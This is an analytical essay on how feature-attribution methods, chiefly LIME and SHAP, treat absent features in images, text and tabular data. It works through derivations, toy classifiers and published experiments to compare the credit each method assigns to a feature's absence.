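LIME's representation of an image can leave out properties that the image has. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", and they mention this as a drawback of choosing any interpretable representation. Sepia is a property of the whole picture, so no list of superpixels can express it. Greying out one superpixel leaves the rest sepia, and the default of filling a superpixel with its own average colour preserves the tone there too. The same drawback applies more often to absent words and objects, because every input lacks most of the things it could have contained.

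### How other methods remove features

LIME is one of many methods that explain a prediction by removing features. Covert and colleagues describe each method by how it removes features, which output it studies, and how it summarises the effects. LIME summarises the effects by fitting a linear model, and SHAP by computing Shapley values. Covert and colleagues treat these three choices as independent, so one can examine what a method does to an absent feature separately from the other two choices.

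They write F(x_S) for the score when the model has access only to the features in a set S. If a method removes features by setting them to zero, this becomes:

F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)

In Classifier 1, x₂ is already 0 in the explained input, so removing it changes nothing. The classifier returns the same score whether or not S includes x₂, regardless of which other features S contains. As a result, neither a linear surrogate nor a Shapley value can give x₂ any credit. The removal step causes the missing coefficient, so summarizing the scores differently cannot restore it.

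The table groups the removal methods in the classification by what they do to an absent yes-or-no feature.

| What takes the place of a removed feature | Examples | An absent feature, when "removed" |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value, such as zero or grey | LIME for images; Occlusion, which blanks one patch at a time | stays absent, unless the fixed value means "present" |
| The same content in distorted form | Meaningful Perturbations, which blurs parts of an image | stays absent |
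| Random draws, for example from the data or a generative model | KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP; LIME for tables | can become present in some copies |
| No substitute, because a model can work without the feature | a separate model trained for each set of features | becomes unknown, which need not have the same effect as absent |

Covert and colleagues require that F(x_S) not depend on the values of the removed features. Blurring fails this requirement because a blurred image still depends on the original pixels. Large, smooth objects such as mountains can remain visible after blurring.

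SHAP can attribute part of a prediction to a feature's absence if its reference data contain the feature, because random draws from those data can insert it into the input. LIME for tables also has an entry for every column, including those that record a "no". The text and image versions of LIME do not insert missing features and have no entries for them.

### When a classifier reacts to the mask

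The classifier still receives a greyed-out region as part of the image. In an example from *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.003 when LIME greyed out random superpixels, although the car was still in the picture. A user could easily conclude from such a drop that the background was essential.

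Agarwal and Nguyen then recorded the classifier's top label, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes, for 500 LIME copies of each of 200 images. About 20.5% of the copies received one of just three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). The originals showed dogs, nails and many other things, but scattered grey patches look rather like a puzzle. The probability of the explained class was often near zero whichever superpixels LIME had kept, so the regression had little variation to fit and its coefficients changed from one random sample to the next.

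As a remedy, they used an inpainter, a neural network that fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. They first tested how well it removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways, and gave the results to an Inception-v3 classifier, which had recognised 92.3% of the originals. It still recognised 26.4% of the birds after blurring, 13.3% after greying, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. They claim in the introduction that blurred and greyed birds are three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, which is true of blurring, but the ratio for greying is only about 1.5. Noise hid the birds best although it looks the least natural, so hiding an object and producing a realistic picture are separate aims.

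LIME-G replaces LIME's grey filler with the inpainter's output and leaves everything else unchanged. Agarwal and Nguyen compared the two on 2,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. Lower values are better in all the tests.

| Test | Baseline | LIME | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, ImageNet | 39.7% | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion test, ImageNet | 0.2083 | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
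| Deletion test, Places365 | 0.2151 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |
| Saliency metric, ImageNet | 0.3294 | 0.1191 | 0.1159 |
| Saliency metric, Places365 | 1.117 | 0.9597 | 0.9568 |

The localisation test checks whether the explanation picks out the main object. The saliency metric checks whether a small patch containing the highlighted pixels is enough for the classifier. The localisation baseline uses the whole image as the object's location, and the other baselines use random explanations.

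LIME-G did better throughout, but the gains are modest and the two saliency results are almost equal. An explanation can also score well on the localisation test by marking the object, even if the classifier relied on the background. The deletion test zeroes out pixels, which here turns them grey, so the mask could affect the classifier's output during the evaluation too. These results are therefore only weak evidence that LIME-G is more faithful. The concentration of labels on puzzles and mazes is much stronger evidence that the grey patches cause a problem.

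Inpainting has artefacts of its own. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their inpainter replaced birds with background well, but added feathers and beaks when it had to paint a background around a bird. Because LIME switches superpixels off at random, some of its altered images require this harder kind of inpainting. On average, LIME-G's explanations were more consistent across random seeds than LIME's, but LIME's were more consistent for images of birds and medium-sized objects.

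### Removing a region without replacing it

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) avoided choosing a filler by using a vision transformer, which receives an image as a set of tokens, each encoding a small patch and its position. They removed a patch by leaving out its token. For comparison, they blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in images for a ResNet-50, because a convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels.

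As the black area grew, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the content. The predicted class changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which suggests that the blacked-out area itself caused the change. The transformer usually kept its original prediction, and when the prediction did change, the new class tended to be related to the old one.

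Jain and colleagues next computed LIME explanations with eight different replacement colours. For the ResNet, the most important regions under one colour matched those under another barely more often than randomly chosen regions would. The transformer's explanations could not vary with colour, because its missing regions were removed by leaving out tokens.

Their deletion test is more informative. They removed the regions ranked highest by four explanations: the model's own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four sets of removals changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish LIME from chance. On the transformer, removing the regions from the model's own explanation changed the prediction fastest, while removing those from the random explanation or the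 ResNet's had little effect. This is good evidence that LIME found regions that mattered to that transformer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of leaving out tokens, because the main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method.

Training can also reduce the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained both models on images with half of the patches removed, the ResNet's predictions became much more stable under masking, while the transformer behaved much as before. But a retrained ResNet is a different classifier, so this does not help explain a model already in use.

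*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) addresses the problem through calibration, a correction to the model's scores. This can make the scores of blanked copies more trustworthy, but the copies still contain only what was in the original input.

### Infilling text with a language model

Jain and colleagues regard words as easy to remove. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) disagree in *LIME-LLM*, because deletion produces broken sentences such as "movie bad". The problem is worst when the classifier labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Deleting random words from an unacceptable sentence usually leaves it unacceptable, which gives LIME little information about where the error was.

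LIME-LLM first chooses which words to keep and which to replace. LIME chooses at random, but LIME-LLM gives priority to replacing words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. A large language model then replaces the chosen words and leaves the rest unchanged. It is instructed to preserve the predicted label in half of the copies of the sentence and to change it in the other half, for example by writing "great" in place of "terrible". The method uses only 20 copies per explanation. It then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's scores, with one entry for each token of the original sentence.

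Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers for sentiment (SST-2), toxic language (HateXplain) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA), using 50 sentences for each. People had marked the words that justified each label, and the researchers measured how well the explanations ranked those words above the others. In the table, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the score expected from a random one.

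| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These gains are in agreement with people, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, though the paper describes them as better fidelity. LIME's results for toxic language and grammar are also suspicious. If broken sentences only added noise, LIME would score about 0.5. Its score of 0.255 means it systematically ranked the marked words below the others, so something besides noise must be involved. The reported 135% improvement over LIME on grammar is therefore weak evidence that fluent text helps.

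The filler can also create artefacts. When "great" replaces "terrible", the score changes both because "terrible" was removed and because "great" was added, but the regression assigns the whole change to "terrible". For a sentence of more than 20 tokens, the surrogate has more coefficients than copies, so the result depends heavily on the penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

LIME-LLM cannot give a coefficient to a word that is absent from the input. For example, the sentence "She going home" is unacceptable because "is" is missing, but LIME-LLM can assign weights only to "She", "going" and "home". If the language model replaces "going" with "went", the sentence becomes acceptable, so LIME-LLM attributes the error to "going". This is a reasonable hint about where the error lies, but it does not identify the missing word.

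Infilling can credit a word for the effect of A's absence, even when the classifier ignores that word. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when A is absent and 0 when it is present, and the explained document lacks A. Suppose also that the language model writes A only in the slot of one particular word, and does so in 10% of the copies where that slot is open. The average score is then 1 when LIME-LLM keeps the word and 0.9 when it does not. The surrogate therefore gives the word a coefficient of 0.1, and A still does not appear in the explanation. A would need its own entry in the interpretable representation, switched on in some copies, to receive the credit.

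## What weight does LIME give an absent feature in tabular data?

In a table with yes-or-no columns, LIME can give an absent feature a coefficient, often a large one. If a linear classifier has a weight of −0.6 for a symptom, LIME gives a patient's lack of that symptom a coefficient of +0.6, whether half of all patients have the symptom or only one in fifty. For the same classifier, LIME for text would give the absent feature no coefficient, because it turns the input into zeros and ones differently.

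### How a missing feature becomes a property of the input

For text, a 1 in the interpretable representation means a word was kept, and a 0 means it was deleted. For a table, a 1 means the altered copy has the same value as the explained input, and a 0 means it has a different value. According to the LIME package's documentation, the program draws a new value for each categorical column, based on how often each value occurs in the training data, and records whether it matches the original. The classifier receives the drawn values, and the surrogate receives the 1s and 0s.

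The next table shows this for Classifier 1, whose score is 0.5 + 0.4 x₁ − 0.6 x₂ − 0.3 x₃.

| | Values of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained input | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 |
| One altered copy | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 |
| Another copy | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.3 |

For tabular data, LIME treats the absence of x₂ as a property, "x₂ = 0". The explained input has this property, and a copy can lose it by gaining x₂. In LIME for text, a copy never gains a feature that the input lacks.

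Sokol and colleagues describe the same step more generally. The full representation of a table has one entry for every possible value or range. Suppose one column has the ranges "below 2", "2 to 7" and "above 7", and another has "below 0" and "0 or more". A row with the values 4 and 2 is then (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). LIME drops the entries that are 0 for the explained row and keeps only the ranges the row falls into.

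This step removes some absences. A nurse's explanation has an entry for "occupation = nurse" but none for "not a farmer". In a yes-or-no column, though, "no" is one of the possible values, so it keeps its entry. The step changes nothing for texts and images, because every entry of the explained input is 1.

LIME's coefficient for a tabular feature therefore compares having the value in the explained row with having any other value. A yes-or-no column has only one other value, but when a column has several, the comparison is with a mixture of all the others, weighted by how common they are.

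Many data pipelines replace a column such as occupation with a separate 0/1 column for each occupation. LIME would then list absences such as "farmer = 0". *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) points out that LIME would also sample these columns independently, and so generate people with two occupations or none.

### Why the coefficient is −w

Let zⱼ be 1 if a copy matches the explained input in column j, and 0 otherwise. If the input has feature j, then xⱼ = zⱼ. If it lacks the feature, then xⱼ = 1 − zⱼ. A linear score with weight wⱼ for the feature therefore contains one of these terms:

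- feature present: wⱼxⱼ = wⱼzⱼ, so the coefficient is wⱼ;
- feature absent: wⱼxⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼzⱼ, so the coefficient is −wⱼ, and wⱼ moves into the intercept.

For the explained input of Classifier 1, this gives:

f = 0.5 + 0.4 z₁ − 0.6 (1 − z₂) − 0.3 (1 − z₃) = −0.4 + 0.4 z₁ + 0.6 z₂ + 0.3 z₃

The surrogate can reproduce every copy's score exactly, so the regression gives these coefficients regardless of the proximity weights. The frequency of x₂ doesn't affect them either, as long as enough copies contain it. LIME's top reason for the score of 0.9 is "x₂ = 0", with a weight of 0.6, even though 98% of the inputs lack x₂. The next reasons are "x₁ = 1", with 0.4, and "x₃ = 0", with 0.3.

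The 0.6 is correct in the sense that adding x₂ would lower the score by 0.6. The ranking is less useful as a local explanation, because it is the same for every input. Each coefficient is either wⱼ or −wⱼ, so LIME always ranks the features of a linear classifier by the size of their weights, with x₂ first whether or not the input has it. Only the signs change between inputs.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove a similar result for numerical columns that LIME has cut into ranges. As the number of copies grows, the coefficient of column j in a linear classifier approaches:

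βⱼ = λⱼ × (average of the input's own range − mean of the other ranges' averages)

Here λⱼ is the classifier's weight, and each average is over the values LIME samples in that range. If we treat 0 and 1 as two ranges, the bracket is +1 for a present feature and −1 for an absent one, which agrees with the derivation above. This is only a check, because the theorem assumes continuous columns and equally likely ranges. The kernel width does not appear in the formula.

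The formula also applies when an absence is the lowest grade on a scale. Suppose a table grades a symptom as 0, 1 or 2, each equally common, and the score falls by 0.2 per grade. For a patient with grade 0, LIME gives the absence of the symptom a coefficient of −0.2 × (0 − 1.5) = +0.3. For a patient with grade 1, it gives the mild symptom a coefficient of zero, because the other two grades also average 1.

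Garreau and von Luxburg call this cancellation and consider it a defect. In one of their experiments, with an input near the middle of the data, changing from four ranges to five pushed all ten coefficients close to zero. A yes-or-no column cannot cancel this way because its two values always differ by 1.

They also prove that a column the classifier ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Having many irrelevant absent features should therefore do little harm, but absent features that the classifier uses do cause problems.

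### A rule that depends on two conditions

Classifier 2 outputs 1 when B is present and A is absent, like the door lock with a blocklist. The explained input meets both conditions, so the output is simply the product of two matches:

f = z_A × z_B

A linear surrogate cannot reproduce a product. Without proximity weights or a penalty, we can find the best fit by hand. In the copies, z_A is 1 with probability 0.9, because 10% of the data have A, and z_B is 1 with probability 0.5. The product (z_A − 0.9)(z_B − 0.5) averages zero and is uncorrelated with both z_A and z_B, so it is precisely the part of f that a linear model has to miss. Subtracting it leaves:

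g = −0.45 + 0.9 z_B + 0.5 z_A

LIME therefore gives a coefficient of 0.9 to the card being valid and 0.5 to the card not being on the blocklist. This explanation is more informative than the one from LIME for text, which leaves A out. For the rule "output 1 if A is absent", LIME for text gave an empty explanation, but LIME for tables gives "A = 0" a coefficient of 1.

In the explained input, both conditions are equally decisive, since breaking either one changes the output from 1 to 0. B ranks higher only because each coefficient equals the share of copies in which the other condition holds. Making A rarer therefore does not reduce the coefficient for its absence. If A occurred in 0.1% of the data instead of 10%, that coefficient would still be 0.5, and B's would rise to 0.999.

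The surrogate also understates the blocklist's effect. It predicts 0.45 for a valid card on the blocklist, although the lock never opens for such a card. A user is unlikely to notice this error, because the surrogate explains 91% of the variation in the scores.

LIME's default proximity weights change the coefficients somewhat, because both conditions hold more often in the copies closest to the input. With two columns and the default kernel width, the coefficients become about 0.93 for B and 0.61 for the absence of A.

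### How the package's defaults change the result

These results assume that the user has specified which columns are categorical. Otherwise, LIME by default treats a 0/1 column as continuous and cuts it into quartiles. For most columns this visibly changes only the label, which reads "x₂ <= 0.00" instead of "x₂ = 0".

The exception is a feature that more than three-quarters of the rows have. All three quartile boundaries then equal 1. Each range includes its upper boundary, so 0 and 1 both fall into the range "<= 1.00". Every copy then matches the explained input on that feature, so its coefficient is zero. This means LIME leaves out the absence of a feature that most rows have, which is the kind of absence most worth reporting. LIME also fills the column with values drawn from a clipped normal distribution, so a classifier trained only on 0 and 1 may receive 0.7. Declaring the column as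 categorical prevents both problems.

A user can also turn off the cutting into ranges. The surrogate then uses the numbers themselves, and the coefficient of each undeclared column is a slope per standard deviation. For x₂ the standard deviation is 0.14, so its coefficient is −0.6 × 0.14 ≈ −0.08. This version discounts rare features. However, the minus sign describes the effect of having more of x₂, so LIME displays the evidence from x₂'s absence with a negative coefficient.

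Programmers often store tables with thousands of 0/1 columns as sparse matrices, which save memory by keeping only the nonzero entries. For undeclared columns in this format, LIME changes only the nonzero entries of the explained row. An absent feature therefore stays at zero in every copy and gets no coefficient, as in text.

The table compares the results for the same input and the same classifier.

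| How LIME receives the input | x₁ (present) | x₂ (absent) | x₃ (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 | none | none |
| Table with declared yes-or-no columns | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Undeclared columns, default quartiles | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Undeclared columns, no ranges | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Sparse matrix, undeclared columns | positive | none | none |

Converting a table from dense to sparse, perhaps only to save memory, can therefore remove the top reason from the explanation, even though the classifier has not changed.

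Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's default penalty on large coefficients made no visible difference with 5,000 copies, but every range in their setting was equally common. The penalty has a larger effect when a feature is rare. If k copies contain the feature, the penalty multiplies the coefficient of its absence by roughly k/(k + 1), before proximity weights. About 100 of the 5,000 copies contain x₂, so its coefficient drops only from 0.60 to 0.59.

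The penalty matters only for extremely rare features. If x₂ occurred in one row out of 5,000, a run would contain one copy with x₂ on average, and a single copy would give a coefficient of about 0.3. In 37% of runs, no copy would contain x₂, and the coefficient would be zero.

For non-linear classifiers, noise becomes a problem sooner. In Classifier 2, the coefficient for the absence of A has a standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs. If only 0.2% of the data had A, the standard deviation would be about 0.15, which is large compared with a coefficient of about 0.5. A user can detect this noise by running LIME several times.

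**The choice of top features.** LIME shows only the K most important features, ten by default. If K is above six, the package picks the features with the largest coefficients, which for absent features means ignoring how rare they are. If K is six or less, it uses forward selection, which adds one feature at a time and each time takes the one that most improves the fit. For a linear classifier without proximity weights, the improvement from feature j is:

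wⱼ² × qⱼ × (1 − qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of the data that has the feature. This gives 0.040 for x₁, 0.0225 for x₃ and only 0.007 for x₂, since x₂ hardly ever changes in the copies. If a user asks for two features, LIME shows x₁ and x₃. If the user asks for three, x₂ appears at the top of the list with 0.6. To be picked before x₃, x₂ would have to occur in about 7% of the data.

Similarly, when K goes from six to seven in a wide table, a rare feature's absence can go from being left out of LIME's explanation to being the leading reason. The R version of LIME has the same rule, according to its manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2025). It has no default K for tables, so the user's choice of K determines which selection method applies.

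### A test on census data

Patel measured how much a column's representation affects explanations of a more realistic classifier. The classifier was a random forest of 200 decision trees, trained on the UCI Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel kept the forest fixed and coarsened only the age column, replacing each age with the midpoint of its range. There were three, five or ten ranges, either equally wide or with roughly equal numbers of people in each.

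Patel generated LIME and KernelSHAP explanations for the same 120 people under every version of the data. Both methods rely on random sampling, so Patel also ran each one repeatedly on the unchanged data. In the table, a value above 1 means that coarsening the ages changed the age coefficient more than a rerun typically did.

| Age ranges | KernelSHAP: change relative to a rerun | LIME: change relative to a rerun | People whose predicted class changed |
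|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP reacted clearly in all six versions and LIME in only two. Part of this contrast arises because LIME is noisier, so the result does not mean that LIME is more robust. After rescaling to make the two methods comparable, LIME's coefficients for age varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats as KernelSHAP's values. Patel also suggests that a straight line fitted across several age ranges smooths out the steps between them, and that any change in the prediction must appear in the Shapley values, whereas in LIME it can go into the intercept. The study cannot separate these causes, and it covers only one column of one dataset.

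The coarsening hardly changed the order of the features, and for both methods the three most important features were typically the same before and after. Someone who uses an explanation only to find the top features would therefore not notice a difference, though they might if they compared the sizes of the coefficients.

Patel did not test absent features, but the study's setup affects how their coefficients can be read. The main runs turned off LIME's own ranges, which would have coarsened the ages even in the control condition. The coefficient for age was therefore a slope per standard deviation, while the categorical columns kept the match encoding. Coefficients for age and for lacking something appeared in the same list but in different units, so their sizes were not comparable.

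Second, the surrogates fitted poorly. The median R², the share of variation that the surrogate explains, was 0.545, or about 0.62 with LIME's own ranges turned on. The surrogate for Classifier 1 fits perfectly and gives an absence a coefficient of exactly −w, but with a real random forest, that coefficient comes from a surrogate that may leave 40% of the variation unexplained.

### A patient without exercise-induced angina

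*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* contains an absence of this kind. The paper trained a random forest to predict coronary artery disease from 11 features, with data on 1,189 patients. It then produced a LIME-style explanation for patient 22, whose predicted risk was low:

- absence of exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion): −0.13
- chest pain type 2: −0.02
- flat ST slope (a finding on the electrocardiogram): +0.19

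LIME gives the absence of angina a weight of −0.13. The explained class is heart disease, so the negative weight means that not having angina lowers the predicted risk. With match encoding, copies of the patient without angina would score about 0.13 lower than otherwise equal copies with it. The absence of angina is therefore evidence for "no heart disease". LIME could include it because the table has a column for angina, with a value of 0 for this patient.

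The entry is medically sensible, since *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes angina during exercise as a strong predictor of the disease. The exact number is less reliable, because SHAP gave chest pain type −0.15 for the same patient, compared with −0.02 from LIME, so the two methods disagree about which feature lowered the risk most. The paper also held back no patients for testing, since its purpose was only to demonstrate the methods, so the example shows what LIME can display and is not evidence about heart disease.

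A less obvious absence in the same dataset is chest pain type 4, which means "asymptomatic". The forest predicted a substantially higher average risk for type 4 than for the other three types. If LIME listed "chest pain type = 4" as evidence for heart disease, only readers who knew the code would realise that the entry referred to an absent symptom, and even they might expect it to count as evidence against heart disease.

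### When an absence is worth naming

The +0.6 for lacking x₂ is useful to anyone who wants to know what would change the score. Suppose Classifier 1 detects malware, and x₂ is a permission that only harmless apps request. An attacker could then disguise a malicious app by requesting that permission. The developers need to know this even though 98% of apps lack the permission.

The same entry is much less useful to someone who asks why this app scored higher than others, because almost all the others lack x₂ too. With the whole dataset as the reference, the Shapley value of x₂ = 0 is only 0.012.

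Wide tables make the problem worse. A hospital might record 500 diagnoses as yes-or-no columns, with five of them marked yes for a typical patient. If a linear classifier has its ten largest weights on rare diseases, the ten features LIME lists by default will be the same for nearly every patient. The list will consist of diseases the patient does not have, and will omit the five diagnoses that distinguish the patient from others.

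The absence of a feature is stronger evidence when the feature is common among similar cases, even if it is rare overall. Hardly anyone has a rash on a given day, so the lack of one is normal. But if a patient has a fever, a cough and recent contact with a measles case, a rash becomes likely, and its absence is important evidence against measles. LIME does not take this into account, because it draws each column independently. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even strong correlations between features disappear from the copies. LIME might therefore add a rash to a patient with no other symptoms as readily as to one with a fever and a cough.

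An explanation could at least print the overall frequency beside each absence, for example "x₂ = 0, as in 98% of the data: +0.6". LIME already computes these frequencies for categorical columns to draw its copies. A reader could then tell an unusual absence from an ordinary one, but not whether the absence was unusual among similar cases.

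## What credit do Shapley values give the same absent feature?

The credit that a Shapley value gives to a feature's absence depends on how often the feature occurs in the *reference*, the input or inputs that the explainer compares with the one being explained. For the input of Classifier 1, LIME for tables gave the absence of x₂ a coefficient of 0.6, the largest of the three. The Shapley value of the same absence is 0.012 if the reference is the whole dataset, because 98% of the data also lack x₂, and 0 if the reference is a row of zeros.

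### Dividing a score among features

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 to divide the joint payoff of a game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the classifier's score for the input and its average score for the reference.

Suppose someone learns the features of an input one at a time, in random order, and updates a prediction of the score after each one. A feature's credit is the change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. As a formula:

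φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S of features without i

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the predicted score when only the features in S are known. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. To compute v(S), the explainer keeps the input's values for the features in S, takes the other values from the reference, runs the classifier, and averages the scores.

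Classifier 2 is the door lock that opens for a valid card (B) unless the card is on a blocklist (A). Its two features can be revealed in only two orders. With the data as the reference, the prediction starts at the average output, 0.45. It rises to 0.9 if we learn only that the card is valid, since 90% of the data lack A, and to 0.5 if we learn only that the card is not on the blocklist.

| Order | Credit for B | Credit for the absence of A |
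|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 |
| A, then B | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.475 | 0.075 |

The two values add up to 0.55, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.45. The door would stay shut if either condition failed, yet the absence of A gets less than a sixth of the credit B gets. This is because most cards are not on the blocklist, so learning that this card isn't on it hardly changes the prediction.

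If a is the share of the data with A and b is the share with B, the credit for the absence of A is a(1 + b)/2. This credit is proportional to a, so if only 0.1% of cards were on the blocklist, it would fall to 0.00075, while LIME's coefficient for the same absence would stay at 0.5.

### Three properties, and what "missing" means in them

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values in machine learning. They consider explanations that are linear in a "simplified input" x′ of zeros and ones, which is their name for the interpretable representation. They prove that only Shapley values have these three properties:

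- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and a base value add up to the classifier's score for the input.
- *Missingness*: if x′ᵢ = 0 for the explained input, then φᵢ = 0.
- *Consistency*: if the classifier changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are included, its attribution does not fall.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the uniqueness result leaves the choice of v open, so each reference has its own unique set of Shapley values. The properties also do not show that the resulting ranking is right, and some logicians dispute that it is.

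The missingness property can allow a feature's absence to count as evidence. It applies to features that are 0 in the simplified input x′, and a 0 there can mean something other than a 0 in the data. Lundberg and Lee write that features missing from the original input must have no impact "if the simplified inputs represent feature presence".

In a table, a 1 in x′ means the explainer uses the input's own value for that column, and a 0 means it treats the value as unknown. The explained row has a known value in every column, so its x′ is all ones. For Classifier 1, x₂ = 0 but x′₂ = 1, so Missingness does not apply to x₂, and SHAP can give credit to its absence.

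For text, Lundberg and Lee describe a mapping in which 1 restores a word's original count and 0 sets it to zero. A word not in the document has a count of zero either way, so its attribution is zero whether or not we mark it as missing.

Sarpong and Commey restate missingness in terms of the reference, so that a feature whose value equals the reference value gets zero credit. This is true for a single reference input, and with a whole dataset as the reference it holds for each comparison separately. The absence of x₂ gets zero credit when compared with any of the 98% of rows that also lack x₂ and 0.6 when compared with any of the other 2%, so its average credit is 0.012.

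### Linear classifiers

The same number follows from a general formula. For a linear classifier with intercept b and weights wⱼ, the predicted score is:

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (over the features in S) + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ] (over the rest)

E[xⱼ] is the average of feature j in the reference. When feature i becomes known, wᵢxᵢ replaces wᵢE[xᵢ], and nothing else changes. The credit is therefore the same in every order:

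φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Lundberg and Lee derive this formula for independent features. It also holds for dependent ones if the explainer fills in unknown values without regard to the known ones, as the calculation above does.

For Classifier 1, f = 0.5 + 0.4 x₁ − 0.6 x₂ − 0.3 x₃, with the data as the reference, the Shapley values are:

- x₁ = 1: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2
- x₂ = 0: −0.6 × (0 − 0.02) = 0.012
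- x₃ = 0: −0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.15

They add up to 0.362, which is the score of 0.9 minus the average score of 0.538. (Lundberg and Lee give the intercept b as the base value in this case. That is correct only if the terms wⱼE[xⱼ] sum to zero. Here the base value has to be 0.538, since the intercept of 0.5 would give a total of 0.862 instead of 0.9.)

For a yes-or-no feature, E[xⱼ] is the share of the reference that has the feature. The Shapley value is then LIME's coefficient for tables multiplied by the share of the reference that differs from the input in that feature. For x₂, this gives 0.6 × 0.02.

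If an input contains x₂, the feature's Shapley value is −0.6 × 0.98 = −0.588. A rare feature therefore gets almost its full weight when it is present and almost none when it is absent. LIME would give x₂ −0.6 when present and +0.6 when absent.

Shapley values help with wide tables, such as the hospital's 500 diagnoses. Suppose each diagnosis occurs in 1% of patients and lowers a linear score by 0.1. For a patient with five of them, all 500 LIME coefficients have the same size. The Shapley values are −0.099 for each diagnosis the patient has and 0.001 for each one the patient lacks, so the five diagnoses rank highest by absolute value.

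Together, however, the absences contribute 0.495, which exactly cancels the contribution of the five diagnoses because this patient has the average number of diagnoses. Someone who sees only the top five features would conclude that the patient scores well below average, unless the display also shows the sum of the remaining features.

### Choosing a different reference

If the reference is a single row of zeros, every E[xⱼ] in the linear formula is 0. For Classifier 1, x₁ then gets 0.4 and both absences get 0. For Classifier 2, B gets 1 and the absence of A gets 0, because replacing an absent feature with 0 changes nothing.

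According to its documentation, the SHAP package simulates a missing feature by replacing it with values from a background dataset. If that dataset is all zeros, "missing" means zero. *Shapley in Context* (2026) also uses fixed baseline values, to explain classifications of financial text, and lists as an advantage of Shapley values that a feature with no contribution gets zero credit. But with a fixed baseline, every feature that already equals its baseline value gets zero credit, even if changing it would strongly affect the classifier's output.

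An absence can get all the credit under other reference inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider the product of two features, x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature has a Shapley value of ½. They also compute Integrated Gradients, which gives the same split for (0, 0) but assigns everything to x₂ if the reference is (1, 0). Classifier 2 is the same product if we take its two conditions, "B is present" and "A is absent", as the features. The next table gives its Shapley values for each possible reference input.

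| Reference input | Share of the data | Credit for B | Credit for the absence of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 45% | 1 | 0 |
| B without A, like the explained input | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| A without B | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both A and B | 5% | 0 | 1 |

Averaging the rows, weighted by their share of the data, gives 0.475 and 0.075 again. The credit for the absence of A is small because it averages a few comparisons in which the absence matters a lot with many in which it doesn't matter at all. Only the last row is relevant to why this card opened the door when another valid card did not, and it gives the right answer.

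### The same predictions under LIME and SHAP

The following table compares the Shapley values with the LIME coefficients. Its top row shows how much the score would fall if we changed that feature alone. The LIME figures for Classifier 2 leave out proximity weights.

| Method | x₁ (present) | x₂ (absent) | x₃ (absent) | B (present) | A (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the feature alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
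| LIME for text | 0.4 | none | none | 1 | none |
| LIME for tables, declared columns | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, all-zero reference | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, data as reference | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.475 | 0.075 |

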